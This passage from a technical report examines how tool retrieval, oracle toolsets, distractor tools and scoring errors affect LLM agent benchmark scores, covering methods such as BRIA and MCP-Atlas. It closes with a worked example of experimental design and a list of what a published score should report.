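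When ToolOmni ran its own searches, it scored 10.8 points higher on ToolBench than ToolLLaMA v2, the best system that used a single search. But ToolLLaMA v2 was 11.8 points behind even when both models had the annotated tools, so better search doesn't explain the gap. GPT-3.5 is a more useful comparison because it nearly matched ToolOmni with the annotated tools but scored 11.8 points lower when it relied on a single search.

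In the cleanest comparison, which uses ToolOmni alone, searching repeatedly instead of once raised nDCG@5 by 4.5 points, to 76.8. nDCG@5 measures the quality of the tool list, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many more tasks the repeated searches helped the model solve.

ToolOmni runs about three searches per task, all before it calls any tools. It could not search for `look_up_order` after the refund failed, so it would have to foresee that it needed an order number. The paper acknowledges this limitation on complex tasks, where the result of one call can reveal the need for another tool.

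### BRIA: trying several candidates separately

BRIA, a method Mazhar and colleagues proposed in October 2026, can search between calls. It also handles cases where better queries can't help because several tools look equally suitable until the model tries them. If the shop keeps its old orders in one system and its new ones in another, the customer's order could be in either. An agent that tries the wrong system first may conclude that the order doesn't exist.

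When BRIA's agent has two or more such candidates, it opens a separate branch for each. Every branch starts with the same goal and facts, can search for more tools, and has no access to the other branches. The agent then compares the results, keeps the useful ones, and drops the rest from its context so that failed attempts don't clutter it.

The branches can only read data, because a change made in one could affect the others. BRIA could therefore look for the order in both systems at once, but it couldn't try out `issue_refund` and `issue_store_credit` to see which one returns the customer's money.

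The table compares the percentage of 75 tasks solved by BRIA, the best single search, and three other methods, all using the same library. FitText repeatedly rewrites its description of the missing tool, and ToolGate checks conditions before and after each call.

| Method | PlanBench-XL: GPT-6 Luna | PlanBench-XL: Gemini 3.8 Flash | PlanBench-XL: GLM-5.3 Flash | MCP-Atlas: GPT-6 Luna | MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3.8 Flash | MCP-Atlas: GLM-5.3 Flash |
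|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, top 500 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 61.3 |
| MCP-Zero | 18.7 | 37.3 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| FitText | 2.7 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 70.7 | 60.0 |
| ToolGate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| BRIA | 22.7 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 53.3 | 93.3 | 74.7 |

BRIA beat the single search in every column, by 3 to 39 points. Its lead over MCP-Zero is much less certain. Out of 75 tasks, BRIA solved zero to five more than MCP-Zero in five columns and twelve more in the sixth, with Gemini on MCP-Atlas. On PlanBench-XL, BRIA used less than half as many input tokens as MCP-Zero, but still used 0.7 to 1 million per task.

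FitText and ToolGate mostly did worse than a single search. Depending on the model, FitText used up its search allowance in 52 to 68 of the 75 runs on PlanBench-XL, and ToolGate in 33 to 68. Mazhar and colleagues had to adapt ToolGate and rebuild FitText from its paper, so the original versions might do better. Still, the results show that repeated searching can be worse than one long list if the agent doesn't search well.

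On PlanBench-XL, the branches seem to matter less than the way BRIA searches. BRIA opened branches on only a quarter of the tasks, and keeping the results of every branch instead of selecting the useful ones made no difference to two of the models and slightly helped the third. A simpler feature had a larger effect. When the agent repeats a query, BRIA returns the next-best tools that the agent hasn't seen, so it doesn't keep getting the same results. Without this feature, GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, a difference of five tasks.

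Gemini scored higher on MCP-Atlas with either BRIA or MCP-Zero than with the gold tools alone (69.3%). Mazhar and colleagues suggest that BRIA helps the agent use its tools better as well as find them. The larger library may also have contained other tools that could lead to the answer, as in the `fetch` example from MCPVerse.

### Tool search from the model providers

Developers no longer have to build such a system themselves, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer a tool search feature. With each, the developer marks some tools for deferred loading, and their full schemas enter the conversation only when the model needs them. The features differ mainly in what the model can see before the schemas load.

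Anthropic introduced its version in November 2025. Claude doesn't see deferred tools until it searches for them by keyword or text pattern. Anthropic reports that this reduces token use by 85%. In its own tests with large tool libraries, switching from loading every tool in advance to searching raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

OpenAI followed in March 2026 with GPT-5.4. Developers can group related tools, and the model sees each group's name and description but not the individual schemas. OpenAI tested the feature on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers connected. Total token use was 47% lower than with every tool in the prompt, and accuracy was the same.

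Google's version, which Loher and Kassner (2026) announced in *Introducing Tool Retrieval in the Gemini API*, has been available as a preview since November 19, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Google Adds Tool Retrieval to Gemini API to Cut Token Costs* (2026), the prompt still includes the name and description of every deferred tool and omits only the format of its arguments. When the model requests a tool by name, the system adds that format to the end of the conversation. The earlier text doesn't change, so the system can reuse its processing of it.

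Rojas (2026), in *Google adds Tool Retrieval to let AI agents manage hundreds of tools*, repeats a warning that a model can't choose a tool that the search misses. This is less of a risk with Google's standard setup, because the model can read every tool's description from the start. That setup is closer to showing the whole library in shortened form than to agentic tool search. The warning applies more to Google's other option, in which the developer's own software runs the search. That option suits a company that has its own tool index or has to limit which tools each user can reach, but it adds a round trip for every search.

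The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' tests of their own products. These tests compare search with loading every tool, not with an oracle toolset or a single search, so they don't measure how often the search misses a needed tool. Search raised accuracy by 25 points for Opus 4 and 9 points for Opus 4.5, and did not raise it for GPT-5.4. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but the results fit the other evidence that newer models handle long tool lists better. For such models, the main benefit of tool search may be its lower cost.

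### Whose score is it?

A score under agentic tool search depends on both the model and the search system. When the only search used the user's message, Kamiński and colleagues could count the reachable tasks by rerunning the retriever without a model. That doesn't work when the model writes the queries. In tests on all 327 PlanBench-XL tasks, GPT-6 Luna was shown a complete route to the answer on 83 tasks with BRIA and on 68 with MCP-Zero, although the library and the retriever were the same. Reachability still limits success, but it now depends partly on the model and its instructions.

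The same tasks can lead to opposite conclusions about what needs improving, depending on the search system. With PlanBench-XL's own retriever, models had usually found a useful tool before they went wrong, so Liu and colleagues point to the choice of tools as the main weakness. Mazhar and colleagues searched their larger, combined library by text similarity, and even BRIA made a complete route visible on only a quarter of the tasks. GPT-6 Luna solved 82% of the tasks with a visible route, which suggests that finding the tools was the bigger problem.

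A tester can learn more by changing one part at a time. Fei and colleagues kept the same library but changed who wrote the query, which made a difference of at least 24 points. *LiveMCPBench* kept the same search system but changed the model, and scores ranged from 31% to 79%. With the model fixed, returning five tools instead of one added 15 points. To compare models fairly, a benchmark should give them all the same search system. Preferably, it should also repeat the test with a second system, because a model may do unusually well with the one it trained on. Someone choosing a finished product can test each provider's model with its own search, since that is the combination they will use.

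The record of each run can show where a failure began. If a clear request for `look_up_order` doesn't return it, the failure is in the search system. If the model never asks for a way to find the order, or finds the tool and doesn't use it, the failure is in the model. A failure after a vague request such as "customer information" is harder to assign, because either a better query or a better retriever might have turned up the tool.

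## Do oracle toolsets overstate capability, and which setting should a test use?

An oracle toolset overstates how well a model will do in a product that has to search a large library. It is a better guide to how well the model uses tools once it has them, and usually to which of several models is better, as long as they all rely on the same search system. A curated pool with similar-looking distractors is the better choice for comparing models. A test meant to predict how a product will perform has to include that product's own search.

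### Three different complaints

Critics of oracle toolsets can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Oracle toolsets can overstate how well an agent will perform in a deployment with a large library. This happens only if the deployed agent has to find its own tools, its search misses some, and the library has no substitutes for them. These conditions largely held in DynamicMCPBench, where Kamiński and colleagues saw scores fall by 16 to 23 points when a retriever replaced the curated pool. On ToolBench, which has many interchangeable tools, some models' scores barely fell. The problem doesn't arise for an agent whose 15 tools all fit in the prompt.

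Critics of oracle toolsets can also mean that the score mismeasures the model's skill in using tools. This is true only if the toolset itself changes how well the model fills in arguments, orders its calls and uses the results. A list of three tools can inflate the score by giving away the plan, or lower it by leaving the model without a fallback, as happened with Claude on MCPVerse. A lower score under retrieval doesn't support this criticism if the model never received the tools it needed.

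The claim that oracle toolsets overstate capability can also mean that the ranking of models doesn't carry over to tests where tools must be retrieved. The ranking can change only if some models lose a larger share of their score than others. On DynamicMCPBench, models kept similar shares of their curated scores when they shared a retriever that used only the request. The ranking is more likely to change when each model writes its own searches. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks with an oracle toolset and model B solves 50%. If A's searches find every needed tool for half of the tasks and B's do so for 65%, A will solve about 30% and B about 32.5%.

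Mazhar and colleagues' test on 75 MCP-Atlas tasks showed such a reversal. GLM-5.3 Flash solved five more tasks than Gemini 3.8 Flash when both had only the gold tools, but 14 fewer when both searched with BRIA.

### The case for handing over the tools

If a model fails a task with an oracle toolset, tool search can't be the cause. Testing with an oracle toolset is therefore a natural first step in finding out why an agent fails, and a useful check that the tasks are solvable.

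Scores also stay comparable when retrievers change. Retrievers improved noticeably between 2025 and late 2026, so a leaderboard with a built-in retriever would either go out of date or require rerunning every old model after each upgrade. Kamiński and colleagues keep their pool fixed for this reason.

Many products also have a short list of tools that an engineer picked in advance, which is a good argument for testing with a curated pool but a weaker one for testing with an oracle toolset. The engineer picks tools for a whole job, such as customer service, and the agent gets the same list whether the customer wants a refund or an exchange. The annotator who builds an oracle toolset picks tools for a single task with a known solution. Other products have far too many tools for anyone to pick by hand. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* mentions that the automation company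 Zapier has a catalog of 30,000 tools.

An oracle toolset also depends on an accurate list of gold tools. Kamiński and colleagues argue that nobody can derive such a list from the request alone, and that these lists tend to include tools the task doesn't require. Their own pipeline shows that a reliable list is possible but takes work. It starts from a successful run and discards a drafted task if that run doesn't produce every required effect. About a quarter of the drafts fail this check. A manual review of 100 finished tasks found that 98.9% of the requirements matched the successful run, and that all the matching ones were necessary.

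### How the list gives away the answer

An oracle toolset doesn't test whether an agent can find tools or decline when none will work, both of which agents often have to do. A less obvious fault is that it reveals part of the solution, because the annotator derives the list of tools from that solution.

Suppose the shop refunds broken goods within 30 days and gives store credit after that. Two customers send the same message about a broken kettle, one ten days after buying it and the other after sixty. The first customer's oracle toolset contains `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The second customer's has `issue_store_credit` instead of `issue_refund`. Each toolset offers only one way to compensate the customer, so a model that never checks the purchase date gets both cases right. In a real shop, it would have both tools and get one case wrong.

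The schemas also reveal much of the sequence of steps. If `issue_refund` requires an order number and `look_up_order` is the only tool that returns one, the model can work out which tool to call first without understanding the customer's problem.

A tester can check for this kind of leak by deleting the purchase date from both orders. The model then has no basis for choosing between a refund and store credit, so it should ask for the date. If it still compensates both customers correctly, it inferred the answer from the tool list. Showing both tools for both customers removes this leak. Comparing an oracle toolset with a curated pool doesn't isolate the leak's effect, because with the added tools the model can no longer infer the plan from the list and also has more wrong tools to choose from.

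### MCP-Atlas, a middle case

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives models only some of this help. It describes 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Human experts wrote and checked the tasks, spending an average of 4.6 hours on each. For each task, the model sees a curated pool of 6 to 37 tools, about 15 on average. It needs between two and eight of them, and the rest are distractors.

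In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, along with the start date and locality of the company's most engaging campaign. The model needs a tool for searching papers and two tools for the note-taking application Notion, which holds the campaign data. The nine distractors are three other Notion tools, three tools for the messaging service Slack, two that look up the owners of web addresses, and one that reads a knowledge graph of stored facts. Some of these are plausible choices, and others are easy to rule out.

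Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, shows how an older model, GLM 4.5, failed this task. The model found the paper, searched the knowledge graph for the campaigns, and found only records about a construction company. It then reported to the user that it couldn't find any campaign data. GPT-5 queried Notion and found that three campaigns were tied for first place.

A language model scores the final answer against a list of facts the answer should contain, with half credit for partly correct ones. A run passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit, whichever tools it used. In the May 2026 version, Meta's Muse Spark came first of 20 models with 82.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 40.2%. Raising the threshold to 90% of the credit would lower Muse Spark's score to 71.2%.

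Scores have risen since then. On Scale AI's leaderboard in late October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the first two is uncertain. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

A language model also assigned a main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failed runs from the May version. It attributed 63.3% of them to problems other than tool calls, such as stopping too early (18.7%), misunderstanding the task (15.1%) or combining correct results wrongly (12.0%). In 10.5% the tested model used no tools, and in 9.0% it chose the wrong tool. Since about a third of all runs failed, choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of failure in about 3% of all runs.

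That 3% does not measure the distraction loss. GLM 4.5's failure could count as choosing the wrong tool or as stopping too early, but a distractor played a part either way. Measuring the loss would require running the same tasks again without the distractors, which Bandi and colleagues leave to future work. Mazhar and colleagues ran some of the tasks with only the gold tools, but they compared the results with retrieval from a larger library, not with the benchmark's own pools.

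### When the scoring is wrong

A score can change for reasons unrelated to the model or its tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
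| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL, version 4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

In one run from τ²-Bench, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708. The scoring program failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another run, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without processing either return. This run passed because the expected final state of the database was the same as its initial state.

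The audit covers only one model per benchmark, so the rates may differ for other models. Vaghasiya and colleagues also use it to introduce their own benchmark, which first checks the outcome with a program and uses a language model only for questions such as the quality of the reply. Experts agreed with 95.5% of its verdicts, though on different tasks. The result for MCP-Atlas matters most for the highest-scoring models. The best model now fails only about 12% of the tasks, so if many of the wrong verdicts are undeserved failures, they could account for much of that 12%.

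Scoring errors can hide an effect of the tool list or create one. If a fraction a of the true successes fail and a fraction b of the true failures pass, a model with a true success rate of p gets a score of

score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

When a and b are the same in two conditions, the difference between the scores is the true difference multiplied by (1 − a − b). With a = 10% and b = 5%, a true loss of 8 points is measured as 6.8. The problem is larger when the error rates depend on the tool list. For example, a longer list may give the model more valid routes to the goal, while the scoring program accepts only the original one. If a then rises from 10% to 20% while the true success rate stays at 60%, the score falls by 6 points, and a tester could easily conclude that the extra tools had distracted the model.

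Repeated runs can also differ by more than the effect a tester is looking for. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings, and scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If tasks succeeded or failed independently, the expected standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points, and lower if some tasks were reliably easy or hard. Something that affects many tasks at once, such as a server outage, may have contributed. The benchmark's software also has a language model write new scoring criteria for each run.

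Changes to the test software can affect scores as much as changes to the tools. In April 2026, Scale AI gave MCP-Atlas a better judge, added retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Scale AI's *open sourcing mcp atlas* lists earlier scores of 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The later scores were 69.8% and 70.3%, so Claude's eight-point lead disappeared, though different reasoning settings may have contributed.

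Faulty tasks lower scores too. On Princeton's agent leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on τ-bench's original airline tasks and 71.8% on a cleaned set, though the cleaning may have removed hard tasks as well as faulty ones. Kamiński and colleagues found that the reference solutions for 104 of 750 tasks in DynamicMCPBench didn't reliably produce the required effects. Leaving out those tasks raised every model's pass^3 by about six points without changing the ranking.

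### When the descriptions are poor

Most tools have flawed descriptions. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had a language model check 856 tools from 103 MCP servers against a list of good practices. The model found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% did not state clearly what the tool does. Other common defects were omitting the tool's limitations, not saying when to use it, and leaving parameters unexplained.

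The description of one tool for historical share prices calls for either a period or a start and end, but doesn't name the two date parameters or give their format. A model that needs prices from last March may therefore request several years of data. This kind of defect hurts performance even with an oracle toolset.

A vague description of a tool's purpose does more harm on a longer list, because the model has more alternatives to choose from. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared servers that did the same job and found that models picked the one with a good description 72% of the time, when chance would give 20%. Faghih, Wang and colleagues, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, found that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models use it. Part of a measured distraction loss may therefore occur because the gold tool has a worse description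 than its neighbours.

When Hasan and colleagues had a language model fill in all the missing parts of the tool descriptions, the success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the agents took 67% more steps, and performance got worse in 16.67% of cases. Removing the examples again made no significant difference, so some of the additions were unnecessary. A tester can measure how much the descriptions matter by running the same long tool list with the original and the improved descriptions.

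### A test that separates the causes

To separate these causes, a tester can run the same tasks under several conditions:

| Condition | What the model sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The request and the usual instructions | Tasks the model can solve without tools |
| Oracle toolset | The gold tools | Use of tools, as a baseline |
| Curated pool, random | Gold tools and random distractors | The effect of extra tools |
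| Curated pool, hard | Gold tools and hard negatives | The effect of similar tools |
| Whole library | Every tool | The effect of a long list |
| Retrieval | The retriever's top k | Success with real search |
| Completed retrieval | The same list, plus any missing gold tools | Missing tools and extra tools separately |
| Gold tools removed | Only the hard negatives | Declining |

Everything else should stay the same, including the instructions, the calling interface, the limit on calls and the judge. The two curated pools should have the same number of tools. The tester should shuffle the tools and alternate between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that an outage doesn't affect only one of them. If the whole library doesn't fit in the prompt, it is better to leave that condition out than to paste the schemas in as text, because that change of interface distorted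 GPT-5's result on MCPVerse.

When a model writes its own searches, a test can create the equivalent of completed retrieval by loading the gold tools from the start and leaving the search tool available.

Few testers have the resources to run all eight conditions. For a product with a large library, the three most informative are the oracle toolset, the product's own search, and the completed version of that search. An agent that can spend money or delete records also needs the test with the gold tools removed.

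### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop tests one model on 300 tasks, with three attempts at each, for 900 runs per condition. The library has 1,000 tools, the curated pools have eight distractors, and the retriever returns ten tools.

| Condition | Successful runs, of 900 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 27 | 3% |
| Oracle toolset | 648 | 72% |
| Curated pool, random | 639 | 71% |
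| Curated pool, hard | 603 | 67% |
| Whole library | 576 | 64% |
| Retrieval | 387 | 43% |
| Completed retrieval | 594 | 66% |
| Gold tools removed | 540 (correctly declined) | 60% |

The model scores 72% with the oracle toolset, 66% with completed retrieval and 43% with retrieval alone. The first drop, of 6 points, is a distraction loss, because completed retrieval still includes every needed tool. The remaining 23 points are a retrieval loss, because the two retrieval settings differ only in whether the tools that retrieval missed are included.

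That leaves the 28% of runs that fail even with the oracle toolset. Reviewers read 60 of these 252 runs and find that 15 were really successes. If the same share holds for the rest, 63 runs, or 7 points, are scoring errors. With a sample of 60, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 10 points. The reviewers also read 60 successful runs and find no mistakes. The shop can now account for all the runs:

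| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Success with the retriever's tools | 43% |
| Lost because a tool was missing | 23% |
| Lost because of extra tools | 6% |
| Scoring errors with the oracle toolset | 7% |
| The model's own failures with the oracle toolset | 21% |

The shop should work on its search first, since a perfect retriever could recover up to 23 points. Before trusting the split completely, it should have reviewers read some failures from the retrieval runs, in case scoring errors are more common there. It should also worry about the model's failure to decline in 40% of runs in the last condition.

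To judge whether the 6-point distraction loss could be chance, the shop should compare each task's results with the oracle toolset to its results with completed retrieval. It can't treat the 900 runs as 900 separate samples, because the three attempts at a task are not independent. The model succeeds equally often in both settings on 217 tasks. With completed retrieval, it succeeds less often on 58 tasks, losing 82 successes in all, and more often on 25, gaining 28. The net loss is 54 successes out of 900, or 6 points.

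The per-task difference between the two success rates has a standard deviation of 24.8 points. Dividing it by the square root of 300 gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so the loss is 6 ± 2.8 points. If the shop treated the two conditions as separate samples of tasks, the margin would be ± 6.4 points, and the same loss could be due to chance. Pairing narrows the margin because it removes the large differences in difficulty between tasks.

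The model is also less reliable with completed retrieval than with the oracle toolset. It solves 162 of the 300 tasks in all three attempts, compared with 180 with the oracle toolset, so pass^3 falls from 60% to 54%.

### How many tasks are enough?

MiniMax-M3's distraction loss on DynamicMCPBench was 8 points, from 44% to 36%, and 150 tasks were too few to establish it firmly. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 95% confidence level. With one attempt per task and a separate sample of tasks for each condition, the number of tasks needed in each is

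n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, d is the difference between them, and 7.85 comes from the chosen standard. For 44% and 36%, this gives about 585 tasks.

With the same tasks in both conditions, the number depends on D, the share of tasks whose outcome changes in either direction:

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

The tester needs about 240 tasks if 20% of the outcomes change, and about 360 if 30% change. At 20%, a test with 150 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks, so it could detect differences as small as about 4 points. An experiment that removed its distractors could therefore settle whether they matter much.

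Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks needed, but not the number of runs. With as much random variation as in the shop's example, detecting an 8-point loss would take about 200 tasks with one attempt each, or 76 tasks with three attempts each, which is 228 runs per condition. New tasks are a slightly better use of computing time, but if each one takes an expert 4.6 hours to write, as on MCP-Atlas, adding attempts takes much less work.

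### What to report

Even a well-documented benchmark can leave readers unsure how many tools a model saw. Bandi and colleagues report that MCP-Atlas shows the model 6 to 37 tools per task, but Scale AI's leaderboard lists 10 to 25. The two sources also name different judges for the same scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the paper and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the leaderboard.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that MCP doesn't specify how much of the schemas and results an application has to put in the prompt. Two testers can therefore connect the same servers and give a model very different prompts.

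A published score should therefore come with:

- the version or date of the tool library, and the number of tools in it
- the exposure condition and, for a curated pool, how the tester chose the distractors
- the retriever and its version, the value of k, and whether the search used the user's message or the model's own query
- the average and the range of the number of tools on the model's list
- the calling interface, and whether the prompt contained full or shortened schemas
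- the number of tokens taken up by the schemas and by the whole task, and the size of the context window
- the judge, the pass threshold, and how often human reviewers agreed with the verdicts
- the number of attempts per task and the margin of error
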